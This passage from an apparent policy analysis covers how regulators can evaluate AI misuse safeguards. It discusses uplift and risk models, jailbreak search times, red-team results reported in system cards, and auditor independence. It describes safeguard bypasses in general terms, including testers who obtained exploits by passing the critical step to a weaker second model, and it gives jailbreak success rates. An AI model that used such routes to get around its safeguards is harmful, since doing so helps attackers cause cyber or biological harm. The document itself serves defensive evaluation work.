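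Blocking jailbreaks quickly changes the shape of the curve. Suppose a jailbreak takes a day to find and the developer blocks it after a day of use. The attacker then has to spend every other day looking for a new one, which doubles the total time and returns the result to the 62.5% in the original example.

Average evasion times can also understate risk. Suppose half the attackers find a jailbreak immediately and the other half need triple the time. The safeguards still double the average time needed, but expected successes rise from 0.125 to 0.167 because the faster attackers add more expected successes than the slower ones lose. A developer should run the calculation for each tester's curve and then average the results, rather than averaging the curves first.

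Finally, the equation for p_post gives a wrong answer when safeguards are very strong. If safeguards multiplied the time needed by five, the 120-day attackers would succeed 0.8% of the time with the safeguarded model, compared with 1% without it. Sensible attackers would then stop using the model, so the calculation should use the higher of the two success rates. Otherwise it will count attacks that would have happened anyway as prevented by the safeguards.

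### The safety case and the one-month response

Clymer and colleagues put the uplift model inside a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the AI model can't help a malicious user enough to matter, so the strength of its safeguards is irrelevant. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous and argues that the safeguards contain the danger, with red teaming as a check. Clymer and colleagues' example is a control case that follows the steps in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

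Its top claim is that the safeguarded model doesn't raise a given class of risk above a threshold. Three claims support this. First, the model can raise the risk that much only by helping novices along one specified path. Second, the risk from that path stays below the threshold while the safeguards and the developer's policies are in place. Third, the developer will keep the safeguards in place.

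The claim about the specified path needs most of the evidence. The developer must show, for example, that the test requests represent what attackers would ask, that the testers are at least as capable as the attackers, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The inputs and assumptions of the uplift model are supported only by expert assessment in the example. A regulator who receives such a case should examine those assessments first, because the claims that depend on them can't be any stronger than they are.

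The developer also commits to three policies. It tests the safeguards before release, and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing while the model is in use, possibly through a bounty program. If test results indicate that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the problem within a month, by restricting access if necessary.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure to check whether responding within a month is fast enough. In the simulation, attackers start at random times, and a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless on a set date. The risk then rises gradually because attackers still need weeks or months of work. With the researchers' chosen inputs, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer who responded within one month would be in time.

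In the worked example, fixing a jailbreak quickly limits the risk it adds. Suppose an attacker is halfway through a 120-day attempt when a jailbreak appears. Without the jailbreak, the attacker would finish with a 2% chance of success. If it keeps working, the remaining 60 days count in full and the chance rises to 3%. If the developer fixes it after 30 days, the chance rises to 2.5%. Across all attackers, one jailbreak lasting 30 days adds about 0.01 expected successes to the year's 0.125.

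The simulation assumes that a model whose safeguards have failed behaves like the unsafeguarded one, that how fast an attacker's chance of success improves depends only on their current chance and the model available, and that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when. The last assumption is the least plausible, since news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise never have started.

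The three-month delay also depends on how far below the threshold the risk started. A developer that releases a model with risk just under the threshold would have much less time. A regulator should therefore ask for the delay simulated at the model's actual estimated risk and compare it with the developer's repair times. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary.

### Six assumptions

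The uplift model relies on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

1. Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
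4. The AI model affects the risk only through the time an attempt requires.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The second assumption is false if a more helpful model draws in more people, as RAND's cyber trial suggested it might. A developer can compensate by assuming more attempts. The third assumption matters less than it seems, because the expected number of successes is the same even if attempts tend to succeed or fail together. It does matter if one attacker's jailbreak helps the next attacker, because evasion then takes less effort as the year goes on.

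The benefit of the one-month response depends largely on the sixth assumption. Someone who finds a jailbreak could ask for everything at once and save the answers, and they would still have them after the developer fixed the jailbreak a month later. Saved answers may be of limited use for a long laboratory project, where new problems keep coming up, but the developer's response would come too late for a task that needs only a few answers.

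Clymer and colleagues accept this limit. They say their safety case is hard to make for harms that need few requests or happen quickly, and they leave fast threats as an open problem. The case is also hard to make for a risk with many routes, because no list of requests covers them all. They call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, though they think an uncertain model is usually better than none. They also warn that combining cautious choices could amount to "crying wolf". If a developer doubles each of five inputs that multiply together, the estimate will be 32 times too high.

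### Models of cyberattacks

Other researchers have built larger risk models, mostly without covering safeguards in detail. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing to state espionage. They followed six steps from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025): choose scenarios, model each one, estimate the risk without AI, pick test scores that indicate AI's abilities, have experts translate those scores into changes in the model, and combine the results.

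The model combines its inputs using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from the range an expert gave, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible results.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised the estimated risk. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. Human experts worked on only one scenario, so for the others Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. The simulated experts said AI tools might get in a skilled attacker's way, but part of the apparent drop in risk came from how they expressed uncertainty. They gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which cut off some of the very high values and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their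 exact numbers for decisions.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, went further and compared expected harm with a legal benchmark. For each type of cyberattack they multiplied the number of attacks (N), the chance that each succeeds (P) and the harm per success (h), with and without AI. They added up the differences and multiplied the total by a factor for how widely the model is available:

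extra harm = s × Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI).

The factor s is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the company's service. It is lower for vetted access and can be higher for open weights.

They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion of extra harm a year. To bring that down to $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Its safeguards would have to remove 98.5% of the uplift, compared with 62.5% in the earlier example.

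Both figures are estimates based on inputs that Anterola and colleagues chose for illustration, and they cite no source for their availability factors. The whole estimate scales with a figure of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, which has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They rely only on the finding that the figure for public access exceeds $1 billion, which holds across that interval. It also holds if defenders' own use of AI cancels all the extra harm from phishing and common malware, which makes up 73% of the total.

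The comparison with SB 53 is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because the law's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, while most of the $68 billion comes from many small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the comparison only to give a sense of scale. The estimate would also be hard to check against later events, because a 14% increase would be difficult to detect in a total that is uncertain by a factor of ten.

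### Models of biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues concluded that they couldn't produce a usable number for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check a risk model against, whereas cybercrime leaves records. They also point out a common error in multiplying the probabilities of an attack's stages, which is to include only one way of completing a stage. This understates the risk, because an attacker who has two ways to complete a stage, each with a 10% chance of working, has about a 19% chance of completing it.

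Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did produce a number, for epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause on purpose. The calculation has six inputs:

- how many people have a given level of training;
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory;
- what share would be caught or otherwise stopped;
- what share would try in a given year;
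- how likely a release is to become an epidemic;
- how many people the epidemic would kill.

Righetti then asked what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the estimated chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% a year (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% a year (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, reviewed the work. Their median estimates of the chance of an epidemic were 0.1% before and 0.6% after.

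The two estimates share most of their uncertainty, so their overlapping ranges don't imply that AI might make no difference in this scenario. If fewer people want to cause an epidemic than Righetti assumed, both estimates fall, but the roughly sevenfold increase changes much less. As in the uplift model, the ratio between the estimates is less uncertain than the estimates themselves.

According to Righetti, the uncertainty in the level comes mainly from how many trained biologists would turn to terrorism and from the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic. A developer could test its model and safeguards perfectly without narrowing either uncertainty. The sevenfold increase also assumes a gain that Active Site's trial didn't find in 2025 models, although the trial's laboratory tasks were somewhat different.

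### How far to trust the experts

All these models depend on expert estimates, which can rarely be checked. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 general forecasters on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, but nobody can yet check either estimate against outcomes.

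The Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions for the Active Site trial before the results came in, allowing a rare test of forecasters' accuracy. Most forecasters overestimated the AI group's success rate, which was 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%, while superforecasters expected 16%. The differences between these groups could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that the person who knows the most biology will give the best estimate.

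The same forecasters disagreed far more about the risk of an epidemic. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1% a year, a 200-fold range. After they learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts, the range narrowed considerably and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The narrower range is only weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, since people often move toward a group's view whether or not it is right.

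Experts also differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose estimates were further from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as a cautious expert should. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. One participant estimated that an input would be a third of its baseline value with AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

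Simulated experts cost less than human ones but are no easier to trust. On the scenario that humans also assessed, their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the two estimates of total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, also raises the problem of circularity, because the tool that estimates the danger is the same kind of system that may pose it.

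### Should a regulator rely on such a model?

Any decision about a safeguard relies on estimates of how many attackers there are, how persistent they are and how much the AI model helps them, even if the official never writes those estimates down. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, in the uplift model's terms, the government and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how far p_pre exceeds p_none for the work that the Claude Fable 5 bypass unlocked.

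A regulator can also use a risk model to decide which evidence to ask for next. If the result hardly changes across all plausible values of an input, a better estimate of that input would be of little use. In the worked example, learning how long novices take to find a jailbreak would be far more useful than testing again whether experts can find one.

The main argument against relying on these risk models is that a precise figure can make guesses look like knowledge. Suppose the regulator's limit in the worked example is $100 million of extra damage a year. The AI model passes if there are ten attempts a year and fails if there are fourteen, and no one can tell which number is right. A developer that chooses its own inputs could easily pass without saying anything false. Making the risk model more detailed may only add more inputs that nobody can check. Jackson and colleagues report similar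 worries from their workshop, where participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building from such limited data.

Another reason for caution is that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions, as Righetti notes. And since a risk model covers only the scenarios its builders thought of, participants in the workshop suspected that many current models give a lower bound on the total risk. This is a serious defect if a model is meant to show that something is safe, but it matters less when choosing between two fixes.

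Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different structures. If the models all rank the same safeguard first, a regulator can have some confidence in the ranking even when the dollar figures differ widely. This only holds if the models are independent. Anterola and colleagues took their method and some of their probabilities from the group that built the nine cyber models, so agreement between those two projects would be weak evidence for a ranking.

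A regulator can reasonably use these models to compare safeguards, set repair times and decide what to test. It should use one to approve or suspend an AI model only if the decision would be the same across the whole range of credible inputs. Otherwise, the decision depends on a disputed input, and the regulator should say so. A court applying the test in *Tetra Laval* would probably also want to know whether the decision changes within that range, since the test asks whether the evidence can support the conclusion.

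A regulator could also set some of the inputs itself. The number of attackers, the time they will invest and the damage they could do are facts about the world, so they should be the same in every company's calculation. The EU's code of practice requires developers to use "state of the art" risk modeling but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define the term. The AI Office could publish common ranges for these inputs and revise them each year. Developers would then supply only what they are best placed to measure, which is how much their model helps attackers and how long its safeguards delay them.

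## How developers and evaluators report their results

A regulator must find out how a developer tested its safeguards before using any of these methods. Much of the public information comes from system cards, the long documents in which a company describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The regulator has to work out from these documents which tests used the product on sale, how hard the testers tried, and who decided what counted as a success.

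### The tests in one system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, 2026, describes several safeguard tests in some detail. Three outside firms attacked the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also sent the model harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy.

| | Trajectory Labs | 10a Labs | Gray Swan's chat test | Anthropic's request lists |
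|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Over 6,500 | Over 6,700 | 200 | No figure |
| Attempts per task or request | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Tester hours | About 74 | No figure | None (automated) | None (fixed lists) |
| Tester skill | No description | No description | Program trained on varied attacks | No attacker |
| Judge's error rate | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
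| Margin of error | No | No | No | Yes |
| False alarm rate | From a separate test | From a separate test | From a separate test | 0.34% on claude.ai |
| Baseline | None | None | None | Earlier Claude models |
| System tested | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | The model without its production classifiers |

Trajectory Labs asked its testers to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws, and the testers reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy permits everything Fable 5.1 did in them. But in four of the 11 sessions, the testers got a working exploit after a second, less capable model did the critical part.

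The number of successes is therefore 11, four or zero, depending on who counts and what they count. Zero is correct if the question is whether Fable 5.1 alone produced a working attack. Four is closer to what a regulator needs to know, because real attackers can also use more than one model. Whether Fable 5.1 contributed much in those four sessions depends on what the weaker model could have done alone. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well unaided, but it reports no test of this. Repeating the four tasks with only the weaker model would take little work. Still, if a company had reported only that no universal jailbreak was found, readers would not have known to ask how much its model contributed.

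Anthropic concludes overall that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The 74 hours are weak evidence for this because, by the rule of three, they are compatible with similar testers finding a universal jailbreak every 25 hours on average. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use queries and none of 100 harmful ones. This result is more reassuring, partly because Gray Swan designed the tasks itself. However, the true rate for harmful queries could still be about 3%, and a reader can't tell how many times the program tried each query.

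The results from the request lists have margins of error, but the rates depend heavily on the setup. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that a company places before each conversation), the model gave harmful answers to 5.33% of the harmful requests. With the claude.ai system prompt, it did so for 0.47%, about an eleventh as many. Neither rate includes the effect of the production classifiers. Both rates are averages over 16 policy areas. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the slightly better Claude Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, so the average is a poor guide to protection against weapons-related misuse.

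Readers also can't tell what the margins in the results table mean. Anthropic gives the harmless response rate on claude.ai as 99.53%, plus or minus 0.08 points. That margin implies the equivalent of about 7,300 independent answers if it is one standard error, or about 28,000 if it is a 95% interval. A sentence under the table could explain which it is.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic makes a bolder claim, that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyberattacks than the older Opus 4.8 does. It reasons that the classifiers fired on all its cyber capability tests, and that a blocked request normally goes to Opus 4.8 instead. That reasoning applies only to users who don't get past the classifiers. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision to let everyone use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in source code, since the stronger model then does that work itself. For finding flaws,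 Anthropic could have made a better-supported claim by comparing Fable 5.1 with Opus 5. In one of its tests, Fable 5.1 without safeguards found flaws in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 found them in 79.4%.

### Strong and weak claims

Anthropic and OpenAI report safeguard results differently. Anthropic writes that Trajectory Labs' testers "did not obtain a working end-to-end exploit in any task" with Fable 5.1 alone. OpenAI, summarizing its system card for GPT-6 Astra, writes that the model is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol".

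Anthropic's statement is stronger because a reader knows what would have made it false. Success meant a working exploit, the testers had about 74 hours, and another team could repeat the exercise. OpenAI's statement would be true whether jailbreaks had become two or a hundred times as hard to find, and it could refer to the number of successful requests, the time to a first success, or the number of successful methods. OpenAI bases it on offline tests and on internal and external searches for jailbreaks, including checks that old jailbreaks no longer work. These are sensible sources, but a regulator would need the results from each.

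In a separate safety overview, OpenAI claims that Astra achieved a "Pareto improvement" over its predecessor in handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals, meaning that at least one improved and neither got worse. This wording is more informative because it rules out OpenAI having made the model safer simply by making it refuse more. To support the claim, OpenAI would still need to report both error rates, with uncertainty intervals, for the same version of the model.

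Astra also shows why a single rate may not describe a product. OpenAI trained the model so that the company can make it more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk. The success and false alarm rates will therefore differ between ordinary and flagged users. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI describes three layers of protection against cyberattacks: trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection of misuse. Its newest work was on the model layer. A test of that layer alone could show a large improvement even if the classifiers already blocked nearly all the same attacks, in which case the public would gain little.

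The original Fable 5 card reports the results of a public bounty. According to SC Media, the bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, and participants found no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. Two days after launch, Amazon's chief executive told officials about a bypass. This doesn't contradict the card if the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic maintains. Two narrow jailbreaks in 1,000 hours is one every 500 hours, with a 95% interval from about 140 to 4,100 hours. At that rate, 10,000 people each trying for an hour after launch would be expected to find about 20. Publishing that forecast could have made the bypass less surprising to Anthropic and the government.

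Two other tests in the Fable 5 card are harder to use. 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying and failing to create ransomware, but it attacked Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards, not Fable 5. Fable 5 is more capable and might have responded differently to the same attacks. Another partner tested the final version, but Anthropic didn't name the partner, so outsiders can't judge its skill or independence.

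Government testers' reports can have similar gaps, sometimes for reasons outside the testers' control. The UK AI Security Institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's choice of requests matters little here because the attack succeeded, but if it had failed, readers would need to know whether the safeguards were unusually strong against those requests. The Institute also couldn't verify the final version of the safeguards, so its figure describes an earlier version.

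Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so the refusal rate of the released version is nearly irrelevant to a determined attacker, and developers need to report something else. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, and then compared it with other models.

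### Existing guidance

The most directly relevant guidance is *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a 2025 paper from the UK AI Security Institute. It divides safeguard evaluation into five steps and comes with a short template of questions for developers.

1. **State the requirements.** These should be claims that a test could refute, with the attackers and any assumptions spelled out. Anthropic has published a detailed list of the cyber uses that it wants to block, but the cyber section of the Fable 5.1 card sets no amount of attacker effort that the safeguards must withstand.
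2. **Describe the safeguards.** In Fable 5.1, a probe reads the model's internal activity and screens all traffic. It passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. A developer may keep commercially sensitive details from some readers.
3. **Document the evidence.** Tests may cover all the safeguards together or one component, and may use human testers, existing lists of requests or automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
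4. **Plan regular reassessment.** Developers need to retest for new versions as well as new jailbreaks. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, so a yearly retest would have skipped a whole version.
5. **Justify the conclusion.** The developer argues from the evidence and the plan that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. Ideally, it also publishes this argument with sensitive parts removed.

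The order of the steps matters because a developer that writes its requirements after seeing the results can always find one that the safeguards meet. But the steps don't specify how many hours or requests are enough, so two companies could both follow them and produce evidence of very different strength.

American guidance is broader and less settled. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) lists seven objectives: identify the misuse risk, plan to manage it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, mitigate it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose this work. It has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks.

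The draft acknowledges that safeguards are often brittle, that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate in real-world conditions, and that testers may lack an attacker's time, resources or expertise. Its guidelines are voluntary, so a regulator can use its list of questions but can't penalize a company for ignoring them. President Trump revoked the order behind it, Executive Order 14110, within days of the draft's publication in January 2025, and the Institute became CAISI later that year.

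A third standard, STREAM, deals only with reporting. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, initially for tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, how they got the model to perform at its best, how well the model and a comparison group did, and how the results affected the company's decision. The standard comes with a three-page template and examples of good reporting.

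STREAM covers tests of a model's abilities, so it would improve the evidence on uplift more than the evidence on attacker effort. Most of it adapts easily to safeguard tests. The main change is that a report would describe how hard the attackers tried to get past the safeguards, instead of how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's best performance. Too little effort makes a model look less dangerous than it is in a capability test, and makes safeguards look stronger than they are in a safeguard test. Both errors favor release, so a developer should have to describe the effort in full.

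### Habits that red teams could borrow

Vaccaro and colleagues criticize red-team exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, without establishing whether anyone could use it. They also complain of "terse system card summaries" with too little detail to repeat the work, and note that red-team reports rarely include a baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine.

The best uplift trials avoid these faults. Active Site's researchers registered their main outcome in advance, compared two randomly assigned groups, didn't tell graders which group each participant was in, and published uncertainty intervals. Uplift studies are generally less rigorous than this. Vaccaro and colleagues found that company trials often had too few participants or no control group.

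An exercise in the Fable and Mythos 5.2 system card, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has some of the same problems. Anthropic gave experts 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on one of two scientific scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the results obtained with Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

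People who had seen the model's work made these estimates of what a control group would have done. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Even a small control group of experts working without the model would have given a regulator more information. Mowshowitz also argues, reasonably, that Anthropic should say what result would have crossed its danger threshold. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports the company's decision, but nobody can tell how close the other figures came to changing it.

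Red teams could add control conditions fairly easily. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the AI model alone, and people with the model. For a safeguard, it would be useful to compare the same testers' results using the model with its safeguards, the model without them, and the best alternative available to attackers. The weaker model in Trajectory Labs' four sessions would have been a natural control.

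Registering a plan in advance is harder for red teamers because they must be free to improvise. They can still set the requests, the number of hours, the definition of success and the judge before they start. After searching freely for bypasses, they can retest any they find on new requests under a fixed plan to measure how broadly each one works.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that registration changes results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large heart disease trials. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it very likely explains some of it.

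Comparisons between versions also need a margin chosen beforehand. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an AI attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times to achieve a concrete goal, and a program checks whether it succeeded. This is an excellent check for cyberattacks because it depends on what happened, not on how convincing an answer looks. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and concluded that Fable 5.1 is "comparably robust" to Fable 5. To support that conclusion, the company should state how large a difference it would have considered important and show that the data rule out a difference that large.

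### What developers withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A published jailbreak helps attackers until the developer fixes it, and a list of test requests about weapons may itself be dangerous. A published list can also end up in training data, which makes later tests easier to pass. A full description of a classifier could help rivals as well as attackers.

These reasons justify withholding methods, requests and transcripts much more than they justify withholding numbers. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a judge has a 2% false positive rate or that 12 people spent 40 hours each. Search times are a partial exception, because criminals could pick the easier target if a table showed that one product takes ten minutes to break and another takes seven hours. A short delay for repairs before publication would remove most of that risk. Commercial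 secrecy is an even weaker excuse for omitting sample sizes.

The usual remedy is a public report with a confidential annex for the regulator. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, includes a section on changes to the company's rules for redaction and transparency. METR's October 2026 review of the report's chapter on misaligned models shows why someone outside the company should read the full version. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but examples missing from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A developer could just as easily leave the most worrying jailbreaks out of a public report on misuse.

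An annex is more trustworthy if the developer can't alter it later without detection. The developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits even one letter. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for study plans, in which government AI institutes would keep the plans in a restricted archive and independent specialists would review the methods before the researchers collect any data.

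A regulator that has the transcripts could check the judge with little effort. Suppose a firm sends 6,500 requests and the judge finds no successes. Experts then read 300 randomly chosen answers and also find none. By the rule of three, at 95% confidence, the judge could still have missed successes in up to 1% of the answers, or 65 of them. The regulator might therefore want experts to read the most suspicious answers too.

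Independent replication gives stronger evidence, but it has to happen before the tested system changes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an outside test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four families of automated attack. The toolkit is open source, so others can run the same attacks. But the paper is dated June 16, four days after Fable 5 went offline, and the model came back with a new classifier, so nobody outside Anthropic could have repeated the test on the original system. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may change in response to feedback. Developers should therefore keep each tested version available to auditors for a fixed time, perhaps a year.

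### Who chooses the testers

Most developers decide which outside firms test their models, what those firms test and which results to publish. This gives developers a large opportunity to report selectively, even if every tester is honest. Suppose a developer hires five teams, and each has an independent 70% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that at least one team finds none is still 83%. The developer could then publish only that team's result and truthfully say that outside experts found no universal jailbreak.

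A firm that depends on repeat contracts may also hesitate to embarrass its client. The Fable 5.1 card contains no sign of this, and Anthropic published Trajectory Labs' candidate breaks although it disputed them. But this arrangement has caused serious trouble in other industries. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants ordinarily chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Under the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

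An AI regulator could copy most of this by keeping a list of qualified firms, assigning them to developers, charging the developers a standard fee and having a second team repeat part of the work. The main obstacle is that few firms have the necessary skills, especially for biological weapons, and some of them already work for the companies they would test. Random assignment from a list of three or four firms would still be better than letting the developer choose.

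One advantage of repeat testers is that their results are easier to compare. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs gave Fable 5.1 the same tasks that Anthropic had reported for Fable 5 and Opus 5. But a developer that knows the tasks may tune its classifiers to them, even unintentionally. Using both old tasks, for comparison, and secret new ones would avoid this. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to work more closely with the US government on pre-release testing, and government testers could supply the secret tasks.

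### A minimum report for a regulator

A regulator could require the following from every developer that relies on misuse safeguards. Most of it would fit on two pages, with methods and transcripts in a confidential annex.

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| The attacker and the level of protection required | Without them, no result can count as a failure |
| The exact model, classifiers and settings tested, and any differences from the product | Attackers will face the product |
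| The number and source of the requests, with an expert's check | Easy or harmless requests distort the success rate |
| Attempts per request and the rule for counting successes | The same test can yield 1% or 100% |
| The number of testers, their skill, and the hours each one spent | A few experts and a large crowd can miss different bypasses |
| Every test carried out, including failed and unfinished searches | Selected results can make any safeguard look strong |
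| Who chose and paid the testers | Testers may want to please a client |
| The judge's error rates and who settled disputed cases | A small error rate can swamp a low success rate |
| Full and partial successes, with intervals | A single percentage hides both quality and uncertainty |
| Results for the unsafeguarded model and the best alternative | They show what the safeguard protects and whether attackers need this model |
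| False alarms at the same settings, by subject | Refusing everything would stop all misuse |
| Known bypasses, with the dates of discovery and repair | A bypass does harm only while it works |
| What the developer withheld and who has seen it | Outsiders can then judge how much to trust the summary |
| The date of the next test and the events that would bring it forward | Both models and attacks change quickly |

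A hypothetical company might write, "In extensive testing, independent experts found no universal jailbreak, and our safeguards are significantly more robust than before." A version that meets the minimum could read as follows.

> We require that fewer than one in ten professional security testers can get a working exploit within 40 hours. In March, the regulator assigned 12 such testers to version 4.2, the version on sale, and we paid a standard fee. Each spent 40 hours on 60 tasks approved by an outside expert, and together they made 31,000 requests, or about 520 per task. This was our only test of version 4.2. Two testers succeeded, after 22 and 35 hours (17%, 95% interval 2% to 48%), so we have not shown that we meet our requirement. Each method worked on one task and failed on 20 new ones. There were no partial successes. A program confirmed the exploits by running them, and experts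 who reread 300 other answers found no missed successes. The unsafeguarded model completed 41 of the 60 tasks, and the best open-weight model completed 12, including one of the two that the testers unlocked. Version 4.2 blocked 20 of 10,000 legitimate security requests, or 0.2% (interval 0.1% to 0.3%). We repaired the two bypasses after three and six days and know of no others. The regulator holds the methods and transcripts. We will test again in June, or sooner if anyone reports a universal jailbreak.

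The original sentence could be true of this test, since neither method was universal and the previous version may have been worse. Only the longer version shows that the company has not yet met its own standard. Even if every tester had failed, the company would have needed 29 testers, not 12, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten would succeed.
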